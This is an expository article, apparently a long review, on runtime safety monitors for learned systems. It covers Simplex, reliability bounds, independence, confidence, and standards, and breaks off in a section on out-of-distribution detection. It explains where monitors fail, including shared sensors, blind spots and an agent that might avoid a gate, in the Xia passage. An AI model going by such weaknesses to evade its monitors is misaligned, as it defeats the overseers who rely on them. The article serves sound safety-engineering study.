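# Runtime monitors for safety-critical AI: whether they should be independent of the system they watch, and whether they should report their confidence

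## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor watches an AI system as it runs and assesses whether what the system is doing, or is about to do, is safe. If it finds a problem, the monitor can warn a person, block the action or hand control to a simpler system. Engineers build monitors for cars, robots, aircraft and power grids and, more recently, for software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other programs. There is no standard term for these components. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" among others, and work on agents often uses "gate".

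A neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images learns from examples. No written specification defines where its competence ends, and there are far too many possible images to test them all before the car goes on the road. Some errors will therefore occur in use, and a monitor is needed to catch them.

### The parts and the deadline

In a self-driving car, for example, the monitored system is a neural network that turns camera images and LiDAR readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. (LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.) The monitor is a braking check that uses LiDAR alone. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out such a check in detail. The fallback, the simpler action that takes over when the monitor flags a problem, is braking to a stop. Control engineers call this pairing of a complex controller with a simple,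 dependable one the Simplex architecture.

The check uses geometry and nothing learned from training data. The LiDAR's lasers sit one above the other, and for each vertical column of reflections the program computes the slope from one point to the next. A road is nearly flat, so the program treats a change in slope of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle. For each obstacle that the driving model's own list of objects doesn't cover, the program works out whether the car and the obstacle could be in the same place within the time the car needs to stop. If they could, it brakes.

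An alarm is of use only while the fallback can still work. For a braking car the distance needed is

*D* = *vL* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *L* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. Bansal and colleagues solved this for the highest speed at which *D* still fits inside the range where the check is certain to detect an obstacle. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit came to 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Now let the alarm come half a second late. The car covers almost nine metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The verdict was correct and the crash happened anyway.

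A monitor may be certain to detect every fault eventually, yet unable to guarantee detection within any fixed number of steps. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), give the example of a system whose visible behaviour can stay normal for an arbitrarily long time after a fault before it changes. Eventual detection is not enough for a car, because it may come too late.

The deadline also depends on the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may have no safe way to stop at once. In such cases the monitor has to raise an alarm early enough to allow a slower, more careful manoeuvre.

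### Four outcomes

At any moment, the monitored system either is or is not failing to handle a danger, and the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent. This gives four possible outcomes, all of which can occur in the car example.

Most of the time no alarm is needed. The road is clear, or the driving model has detected the parked car ahead and is slowing down.

A monitor averts a hazard when, for example, the driving model misses a parked car in its lane, but the LiDAR check finds it and the vehicle stops in time. Bansal and colleagues simulated this case by deleting the parked car from the driving model's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as if the vehicle had braked from the first instant, which is the best any monitor with this fallback could do.

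A monitor can be excellent at detecting model errors and still brake unnecessarily. Suppose the parked car were in the next lane and the driving model missed it again. The self-driving car would pass it without harm, but the original check would still brake because, according to Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) in *Synergistic Simplex*, it treats its whole field of view as the car's own lane. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods for looking for wrong predictions instead of violations of safety.

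A missed hazard can be fatal, and the LiDAR check can miss one in at least two ways. First, bad weather shortens the sensor's range. By the rule of thumb in the 2022 paper, haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold, so in dense fog a range of 100 metres shrinks to one. Unless something else recognises the fog and slows the car, the check will raise no alarm until it is too late. Second, the check skips every obstacle that the driving model has already listed, so it raises no alarm if the model detects a lorry and then steers into it. The check covers only failures to notice that an obstacle exists. It did well at this in testing. Across 7,565 real obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic comparison found 163 possible misses, and inspection by hand traced all of them to inaccurate labels or to detections split into several pieces. But the recordings came from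 16 scenes in clear weather, so they are little evidence of how the check performs in fog.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures: Safety Gain for the benefit of the monitor, Residual Hazard for the danger that remains, and Availability Cost for the performance the monitor takes away. A related measure is coverage, the share of the monitored system's dangerous failures that the monitor catches and averts, so an alarm that comes too late doesn't count.

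Adjusting a monitor to miss fewer hazards usually makes it raise more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a software agent keeps looping. At a strict threshold, it caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, but about one alarm in seven was false. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a human operator.

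### What a monitor can observe

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional safety monitor as one that observes a system's inputs, states and outputs, and the state of its environment. For a learned system, each of these provides different information.

A monitor that watches the inputs checks whether a camera image resembles the training images, or whether there are water drops on the lens. It needs no knowledge of the driving model, so it is only a rough guide to the model's errors. Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. A monitor can also watch the network's internal activity, which is the set of values its artificial neurons take on a given image. This activity holds more information about what this particular model will do,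 but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which part of the network to watch. Outputs are easier to interpret. For instance, an object that appears and vanishes from one video frame to the next is probably an error.

The LiDAR check adds distance measurements of the physical world. These are strong evidence of whether something is there but poor evidence of what it is, so a monitor that has to distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle needs more than distances.

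Since no monitor observes everything, Bollig allows three verdicts: the property holds, the property fails, or the observations so far are inconclusive. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which deals with software agents, uses four: permit, reject, inconclusive and error. The error verdict matters because a monitor can crash or run out of time. Two monitors are not interchangeable if one sometimes returns no verdict, even if they agree whenever both return one.

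### What "independent" can mean

The word "independent" is central to arguments about monitors, but people use it to mean at least six different things. The nuclear industry has had the same problem for longer. A World Nuclear Association working group listed "separation" among the concepts that regulators often define vaguely or inconsistently. The term covers physical separation, electrical isolation, functional independence and independence of communication.

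A monitor may have its own sensors. The LiDAR check has separate logic but shares its sensor with the driving model, which in the 2026 simulations takes in LiDAR as well as camera images, so a faulty LiDAR unit could mislead both. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulates a power grid in which a language-model agent, or any other controller, asks to let solar plants export more power, and a gate checks by physical calculation whether the voltage will stay within limits. Although the gate's reasoning was entirely separate from the agent's, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests when both relied on the same false measurements. A gate with separate meter readings approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but it also turned down 22% of the safe ones. Xia had placed all the requests close to the limit, so these are rates for hard cases.

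Separate hardware protects against a crashed processor or a failed power supply, but not against a design error present on both machines. Components that look redundant may also share software, calibration or a communication link.

Geometry and a neural network use different design methods, and the hope is that different methods have different faults. Nuclear regulators have been wary of assuming this. In a 1996 draft guide quoted by the National Academies, Canada's regulator warned that software may compromise diversity when several components use it for similar functions, and asked for diversity of function, sensors and timing as well. Regulators worry about common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the monitored system and its monitor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is devoted to common-cause failures that arise from hidden design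 defects.

A strict reading of independence also requires the monitor to use no information from the monitored system when it forms its verdict. The LiDAR check does not meet this requirement because it uses the driving model's list of objects, and the 2026 version also uses the model's estimate of where the lanes are.

A fifth meaning is that the monitored system cannot alter or bypass the monitor. Computer security has called this kind of checker a reference monitor since the early 1970s. Every request must pass through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is open to complete analysis. Xia's gate sits outside the agent for this reason. In Xia's trials, agents that could choose whether to consult the gate did so in 93–100% of episodes. Making consultation compulsory did not reduce violations, because the remaining ones were violations the gate failed to detect. An agent with a motive to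 avoid the gate would be a harder test.

An engineer can choose the monitor's sensors, hardware, method, data links and access rights, but not whether its failures will be statistically independent of the monitored system's. Independence means that a failure of the monitored system makes a failure of the monitor no more likely, and it has to be measured on the finished pair. Suppose the driving model misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the check also misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the check misses one in ten of the obstacles that the driving model misses, perhaps because both do badly in fog, joint failures happen one time in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often, although each component's overall miss rate is unchanged. The joint failure rate therefore depends on the monitor's miss rate on the cases that the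 monitored system gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues assume in their proof that the check never fails within its verified domain. This assumption rules out joint failures there, but how often the car leaves that domain still has to be measured.

### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" is just as ambiguous. The driving model may attach a score of 0.99 to its output that the road is clear. This score is the model's confidence in its own output, and it usually comes from a function called softmax, which scales the network's raw outputs so that they add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax was never designed to produce meaningful probabilities and that a network can be wrong even when its score is high. A monitor may use the score as evidence, but the score is not the monitor's own confidence.

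The monitor's confidence applies to its verdict on the current input, as in "unsafe, 80%". According to the same survey, the alert in most studies of machine learning monitors is a simple flag with no confidence level.

Assessors have a different kind of confidence. They decide whether the car may drive at all, based on a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes their confidence as the amount of trust one can place in that argument. It may involve a number when the claim includes an estimate, such as a reliability figure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says confidence then reflects how uncertain we are about the estimate. For example, an assessor might be 95% sure that the check misses fewer than one hazard in 10,000. Confidence may instead be closer to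 a list of open doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the main claim counts as unsupported until reviewers have either refuted each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk.

The confidence a monitor reports can differ completely from the confidence it deserves. The LiDAR check reports no confidence, yet an assessor can have a good deal of confidence in it because they can analyze the geometry. An assessor may have no good reason to trust a monitor that prints "99%" beside every verdict.

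A monitor's reported confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the monitor is right. About 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence should be correct, and likewise at other levels. If only 70% of those verdicts are correct, the monitor is overconfident. A calibrated monitor can still be useless. If one moment in a hundred is dangerous, a monitor that always answers "safe, 99%" is perfectly calibrated but never detects danger.

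### The two questions

The first question in the debate is whether a monitor may contain anything learned from data or should consist only of rules, physics and formal specifications. Information exchange also matters, because a monitor with no learned components may still use learned outputs, as the 2026 check does with lanes. Much of the argument is about which design makes the monitor less likely to fail together with the system it watches. Both designs can be protected equally well from tampering by that system, because a learned monitor can also run on its own computer with its own sensors.

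The second question is whether the monitor should give only a verdict or also the probability that the verdict is right. This can be decided separately from the first question, since a hand-written rule can report a confidence and a neural network can return only a yes or no.

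## The case for a simple, independent monitor with nothing learned in it

The argument for keeping learning out of monitors comes mainly from control engineers and people who assess nuclear and aircraft systems. They observe that nobody can show that a complex controller is free of dangerous faults. If engineers can show this for a much smaller program, they argue, the safety of the whole system should depend on that program.

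### Simplex

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version of the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His Simplex architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, says the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one.

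Sorting a list is a simple example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that may contain bugs, and a slow one that she has proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails, the system runs the slow program on the original list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does. The design works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

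A car can't undo a bad command, so a Simplex rule has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with brakes that give at least 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop. The simple controller only brakes, so a state is recoverable if the remaining distance is at least *v*²/2*a*. Suppose also that the rule runs ten times a second and the driving model commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would be about 2 metres closer and moving at 20.3 m/s, and it would need 41.2 metres to stop. The rule therefore accepts the command if the obstacle is at least 43.2 metres away, and otherwise has the simple controller brake.

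The proof that this is safe is short. The car starts in a recoverable state. In every cycle, the rule either accepts a command that keeps the car in a recoverable state or applies the brakes, which also keeps it in one. So the car never hits the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the driving model, so it holds even if the model outputs random commands. It does assume that the distance reading is right and that the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

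According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide presentation of the 2001 paper, Sha also concluded that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity between components. A rough calculation shows why this could be so. Suppose that a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, and that a complex controller built with the whole development budget has a 90% chance of completing a mission without failure. Three complex controllers that share the budget and vote would have only an 82% chance, even if their failures were independent. But if half the budget goes into a core with a tenth of the complexity, the core alone has a 98% chance.

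### Why engineers can prove a short program correct

Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of what it should do and a way to reason through every path it can take. The braking rule has both, since its requirement is an inequality and its program is a few lines of arithmetic with one comparison. A real check might need a few hundred lines to handle late or missing readings, but an engineer could still explain each line and go through every case.

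Engineers use learning to find pedestrians because nobody can specify, in terms of pixel values, which images contain one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group that included engineers at Airbus, Renault and Thales, explains that learned components differ from classical programs because data, rather than instructions, determine their behaviour. An assessor can trace each line of a simple braking rule to a requirement, but cannot do the same for any one of the millions of numbers inside a network. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, also warns that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe how a learned component behaves.

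Checking every case is also hopeless. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each combination gives a different formula for the output. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can avoid listing them all and prove limited properties, for example that a small change in brightness will not change how a network classifies one particular image. That guarantee is real, but it applies only to that image. The missing specification is the deeper obstacle, since faster tools would not supply it.

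### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Simplicity makes a proof possible, but an assessor still needs to know how much safer the monitor makes the whole system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out an answer in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their paper grew out of a practical problem that one of them had met in the early 1990s while helping to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

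Sizewell B has two systems that can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its own backup components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down, so protection fails only if both fail on the same occasion.

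Assessors can't simply multiply the failure rates of the system and its monitor to get the rate at which both fail, because experiments with separately written programs have shown that their failures tend to coincide. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. The joint failure rate therefore includes a covariance term, which assessors can rarely estimate.

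Littlewood and Rushby avoided the problem by asking instead how likely the secondary system's design is to contain any fault that could cause a critical failure. They call a design with no such fault "perfect", meaning that it will never fail to shut down the reactor, however long it runs. This leaves out failures from worn-out hardware, which engineers understand better and can account for separately. Perfection is a weaker property than full correctness, because a perfect design may still break some minor requirement. A claim of perfection may be wrong, so they call the secondary system "possibly perfect", and its probability of imperfection is the chance that the claim is wrong.

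### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Let *pA* be the probability that the primary system, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *pB* be the probability of imperfection of the secondary system, B.

On any demand, the reactor shuts down if A works, or if A fails and B is perfect. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still work on that demand, but Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the whole system fails is then no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

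These two events are independent once *pA* and *pB* are known. A's failure happens on one demand. B's imperfection is a fact about its design, and it is the same on every demand. If an assessor already knows that A fails once in 1,000 demands, the news that B has a fault somewhere doesn't make A any more likely to fail on the next one. So the probabilities multiply:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ *pA* × *pB*

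*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the same step with two urns. One urn contains all the demands the reactor could make, and its black balls are the demands on which A fails. The other contains all the designs that B's developers might have produced with their methods, and its black balls are the faulty designs. The colour of a ball drawn from one urn is independent of the colour of a ball drawn from the other.

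If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Suppose 100 power stations each have a secondary system designed by a different team, and one of the designs contains a fault. At 99 stations, the protection never fails through a design error. At the other, it could fail as often as A does, once in 1,000 demands. One in 100,000 is the average over all 100 stations, not the failure rate at any one of them.

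If the secondary system instead fails on 1% of demands, an assessor who knows nothing else about it has to allow for the possibility that it fails on every demand that A fails on. The joint failure rate could then be as high as 10⁻³, no better than A alone. A 1% doubt about the whole design therefore supports a much lower joint failure rate than a 1% failure rate does. Littlewood and Rushby say they spelled out the proof in some detail because some people who heard them present the result were surprised and others were sceptical.

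### Common causes

Real assessors don't know *pA* and *pB*. They have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. If A fails during a test, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, in which case B may have the same flaw.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, the only sound reason for linking the two beliefs is a worry of this kind, about something that both systems share. It might be a requirement or a physical part. Hard demands are not a good reason, they argue, because a machine-checked proof about B covers the hard demands along with the easy ones. They therefore set aside a probability *C* for common-cause failures and assume that if there is such a cause, A will certainly fail and B is certainly imperfect. The bound becomes

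*C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB*

where *PA* and *PB* are the assessors' average estimates of the two probabilities, leaving common causes aside.

The extra term soon dominates. The table keeps A's failure rate at one in 1,000 demands and compares a monitor with a 1% chance of being imperfect to one with a 0.01% chance.

| Common-cause probability *C* | Bound with *PB* = 10⁻² | Bound with *PB* = 10⁻⁴ |
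|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without common causes, the better monitor makes the system a hundred times safer. With *C* at 10⁻⁵ it halves the bound, and with *C* at 10⁻⁴ it lowers the bound by only 9%. Neither value of *C* is especially pessimistic. British civil nuclear practice recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby use the same figure in their example, and they note that British assessors often refuse to accept claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system.

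Simplicity and independence therefore reduce different risks. Making a monitor simpler reduces *PB*, but it doesn't protect against a blocked sensor that serves both systems or a requirement that was wrong from the start. Once a monitor is reasonably trustworthy, engineers gain more by separating it from the monitored system and checking the shared requirements than by refining the proof that it is correct.

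The estimate of *PB* is a weak point in the argument. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified design, but they admit that no one has experience assessing such probabilities. The evidence consists of proofs, reviews and failure-free tests. A single observed failure disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers then have to replace the whole component because a repair would not restore confidence.

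Littlewood and a colleague, Andrey Povyakalo, showed that assessors can also avoid the single number for *C* if they "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. This requires no assumption about how the two beliefs are linked. But it gives a confidence level, not an expected failure rate, and a doubt of up to 15% is large for a decision about a reactor.

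### Why false alarms may need a stricter claim

At Sizewell B, both systems watch the reactor and neither watches the other. A runtime monitor is in a different position. The monitored system works continuously, without separate demands, and only the monitor can raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby adapted their result to this arrangement and included the cost of false alarms. The risk per unit of time is at most

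*c1* × (*M1* + *FA* × *PB1*) + *c2* × (*M2* + *FB2|np* × *PB2*)

The part containing *c1* is the risk from missed hazards, where *c1* is the loss from each one. *FA* is the rate at which the monitored system does something unsafe. *PB1* is the probability that the monitor's design contains any fault that could make it miss such an action. *M1* is the rate of missed hazards due to parts that the monitor and the system share, such as a sensor.

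The part with *c2* is the risk from false alarms, where *c2* is the loss from each false alarm. *PB2* is the probability that the monitor's design contains any fault that could cause a false alarm. *FB2|np* is the rate at which a monitor with such a fault would raise false alarms ("np" stands for "not perfect"). *M2* is the rate of false alarms due to shared parts.

A hazard is missed only if the monitored system does something unsafe and the monitor overlooks it. If the monitored system does something unsafe once in 100,000 hours and *PB1* is 10⁻³, the rate of missed hazards is at most 10⁻⁸ an hour, ignoring failures in parts the two share. A fault in the monitor alone can cause a false alarm. If a faulty monitor would raise one every 100 hours, *PB2* has to be 10⁻⁶ to bring false alarms down to 10⁻⁸ an hour as well. The claim made for *PB2* therefore has to be a thousand times stronger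 than the one for *PB1*.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest the same pair of values, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and describe two ways to relax the stricter one. Developers can test the monitor until they have good evidence that even a faulty version would seldom raise a false alarm, or they can limit the harm a false alarm does. A warning light that sends a pilot to a checklist does little harm, whereas an automatic reset that blanks the cockpit displays during a stall, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, could lead to the loss of the aircraft. An emergency stop on a motorway is closer to the second case. For a car that brakes by itself, the limit on false alarms may therefore be harder to meet than the limit on missed hazards, though people who argue for simple monitors often concentrate on missed hazards.

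Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check conditions taken directly from the safety case, such as how fuel should be distributed between an aircraft's tanks. Critical software usually does what its detailed requirements say, and the faults are often in the requirements themselves, so a monitor that checks those same requirements would find little. If engineers can state the condition formally, existing tools can generate the monitoring program from it, which removes one source of human error.

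### What this means for a learned monitor

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about conventional software, but their result also applies to learned monitors. A learned monitor that detects 99% of dangerous situations in testing has missed the other 1%, so its probability of imperfection is 1. Even if it made no mistakes in a test, few assessors would believe that a network trained on examples would never miss a hazard on any input. With *pB* equal or very close to 1, the bound *pA* × *pB* is equal or very close to *pA*, so it shows little or no safety benefit from adding the monitor.

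A learned monitor can still be useful. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the monitored system does, which is far too pessimistic for a good learned monitor. One that missed only one in ten of the system's dangerous failures would make the system ten times safer. But to show this, developers would have to collect many failures of the monitored system and count how many the monitor caught. If the system fails once in 1,000 demands, it takes about 300,000 demands to collect 300 failures. And if the developers retrain the system, its failures may change, and they may have to collect failures again. With a possibly perfect monitor, they would only have to measure the new value of *pA*, because a proof about the monitor doesn't depend on which failures occur.

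False alarms present a similar problem. For a learned monitor, *PB2* is also about 1, so testing has to supply all the evidence for the false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a false-alarm rate below 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby regard about 10⁻⁴ as the practical limit for this kind of evidence.

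The same reasoning counts against some monitors that contain no learning. The argument requires a credible claim that the monitor has no critical faults. A hand-written check with a known blind spot is imperfect, so engineers can't use the bound to claim credit for it unless they can restrict the claim to conditions in which the blind spot doesn't matter. A learned component might qualify if it were so small that engineers could check every possible input. But learned components are usually so hard to verify that avoiding learning is the usual way to support the claim.

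Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) made the same design choice for practical reasons. They wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Dstl, the research laboratory of Britain's defence ministry. In their example, a sensor uses machine learning but the "guards" that monitor it do not. An assessor needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and learning would make the guards more complex and might make their behaviour impossible to verify. Bloomfield and colleagues call leaving it out a reasonable design choice, though they accept that guards could in theory contain learning.

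Their own template shows how hard it is to avoid learning altogether. One guard checks whether the surroundings are suitable. A simple light sensor can detect a gross problem such as darkness, but for subtle changes they turn to confidence measures for machine learning models, one of which the network itself has to learn. They also describe a limit of any check on outputs. A small change in the input can make a network's output jump, but the guard may not react to this sign of trouble if both outputs are within the permitted range.

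The case for a simple monitor is strongest where engineers can describe a safe region in terms they can verify. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the design feasible only if the region is safe, large enough for the system to do its job, and easier to assure than the learned component. The braking rule meets these conditions for stationary obstacles on a clear road. Meeting them would be much harder for a rule to protect pedestrians who might step off the pavement, because a region that rules out every possible collision would hardly let the car move.

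### Quasi-perfect monitors

It is hard to justify a claim of perfection even for a simple monitor. Suppose a monitor has handled 100,000 test demands without a failure. It may be perfect, or it may have a fault that shows up once in ten million demands, and the tests can't show which. Zhao found in earlier work that, because of this ambiguity, testing can provide almost no evidence of perfection. In the worst case consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, even an endless run of successful tests would not increase confidence that the monitor is perfect.

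Zhao and colleagues responded by treating both possibilities as good enough. They call a component quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some very small number ε. Engineers can choose ε so that a failure during the system's whole life is unlikely. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, and with ε at 10⁻⁴ it would have a 99% chance of meeting all 100 without a failure. If *pB* now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

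ε × (1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*

With ε = 10⁻⁷, *pA* = 10⁻⁵ and *pB* = 10⁻², this comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the value from the original formula. When ε is zero, the two formulas are the same.

Accepting the slightly weaker bound allows tests to count as evidence, though how much they count depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. In one of the paper's illustrations, at least 90% of the designs that B's developers might have produced are perfect. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the probability that B is not quasi-perfect is at most 2.5%. If the developers' methods produce a perfect design only 22% of the time, the same tests leave that figure at 74%, and reducing it to a negligible level takes about ten million successful demands. The numbers are only illustrative, though the 22% comes from an experiment in which 6 of 27 separately written programs passed every test. Testing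 therefore seems better able to strengthen a good case for a monitor than to make up for a weak one.

Small doubts about the estimates can also change the result greatly. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻². Without further information, the best guaranteed bound on the expected failure rate is about 5%, because both probabilities could equal 1 in the same remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor can also rule out values above 10⁻³ for *pA* and above 10⁻¹ for *pB*, the bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The whole improvement comes from ruling out those higher values, so the final number depends heavily on judgements that no test has settled.

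Quasi-perfection allows rare failures, but Zhao and colleagues point out that their method still needs some prior confidence in true perfection. If the assessor had prior confidence only in quasi-perfection, successful tests would not raise that confidence, because in the worst case the monitor's failure rate could lie just above ε, where tests are very unlikely to reveal it. An assessor who gives a neural-network monitor no chance of being perfect therefore can't use this method to build confidence in it. A less pessimistic statistical analysis could still give the network credit for a long run of successful tests, but the assessor would have to defend its assumptions.

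### What the standards ask

ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, already allows a highly assured monitor to compensate for a less assured main component. It grades assurance by letter, with A the highest, and suggests that a Level A system can consist of a Level C main component and a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby cite the guideline and offer their formulas as a mathematical basis for rules of this kind.

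The standard closest to Simplex is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It grew out of NASA research and first appeared in 2017. The current edition describes what it calls run-time assurance, in which a safety monitor watches a "complex function". If that function is malfunctioning or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the earlier edition to machine learning by using a learned component as the complex function.

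ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function at design time. The developer must instead show that the monitoring and recovery components meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. This requirement affects learned monitors indirectly, because a developer who wanted to use one would have to produce the kind of evidence that was too hard to produce for the function it watches.

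EASA is still writing its rules for AI. It proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, then published a draft of the third issue of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA foresees in the draft that the most advanced automation will have an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human. If EASA keeps this idea in the final text, it will be asking for an independent monitor but perhaps not a simple one, since a few hundred lines of code are unlikely to emulate a human supervisor.

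In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA also suggested that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. That advice concerns tools, not monitors on board an aircraft, but it follows the same principle as Simplex, which is that an assessor can trust a system less when the independent check on it is stronger.

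ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide a D requirement between two components, for example by assigning the full requirement to the monitor and developing the function it watches under ordinary quality management. The division is valid only if engineers show that the two components are sufficiently independent, by looking for common causes of failure and for failures that could spread from one component to the other. A LiDAR unit that supplies both a driving model and its braking check is a shared part that this analysis has to address. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adapts the framework to AI in road vehicles.

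## The case for a learned monitor

Suppose a driving model reads a 30 km/h sign as 80. The LiDAR braking check raises no alarm, because the road ahead is clear and LiDAR detects the sign only as a flat object on a pole. Engineers could add a rule that the car must obey the posted limit, but something would still have to read the sign. A stored map of speed limits would help, except where a road crew had posted a temporary limit.

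People who defend learned monitors point out that engineers use neural networks mostly for recognition, so many of the networks' failures are recognition errors, which a check can catch only if it can perceive them. A danger may not even block the road. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the robotaxi company Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with open lanes beside it. Distance measurements would show room to pass, but the car should turn around or take another route.

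Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values, so a monitor can't use a hand-written rule to check for one. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls it an open challenge to write formal specifications for systems that work on learned representations. Verifying the network in advance is also hard, partly because robots meet conditions that their training data didn't contain, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021).

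A learned monitor may also have an easier job than the system it watches. Seeing that an image is badly blurred is easier than reading the sign in it, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. But checking the claim "there is no pedestrian here" is about as hard as finding pedestrians.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the monitored system's training data. The simplest kind puts a threshold on the softmax score and raises an alarm when the network's top score is too low. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, credit this method to Hendrycks and Gimpel and describe a later one, by Liu and colleagues, as more effective. It uses an "energy" score, which in its basic form is

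*E* = −log(*e*^*z1* + *e*^*z2* + ...)

where *z1*, *z2* and so on are the network's raw outputs, one for each class. Suppose the raw outputs are 12, 6 and 5 for one image and 7, 1 and 0 for another. Softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the top score is 99.7% for both images. The energies are about −12 and −7. Familiar images tend to produce larger raw outputs and therefore lower energy, so a threshold of −10 would flag only the second image. Engineers choose the threshold from data.

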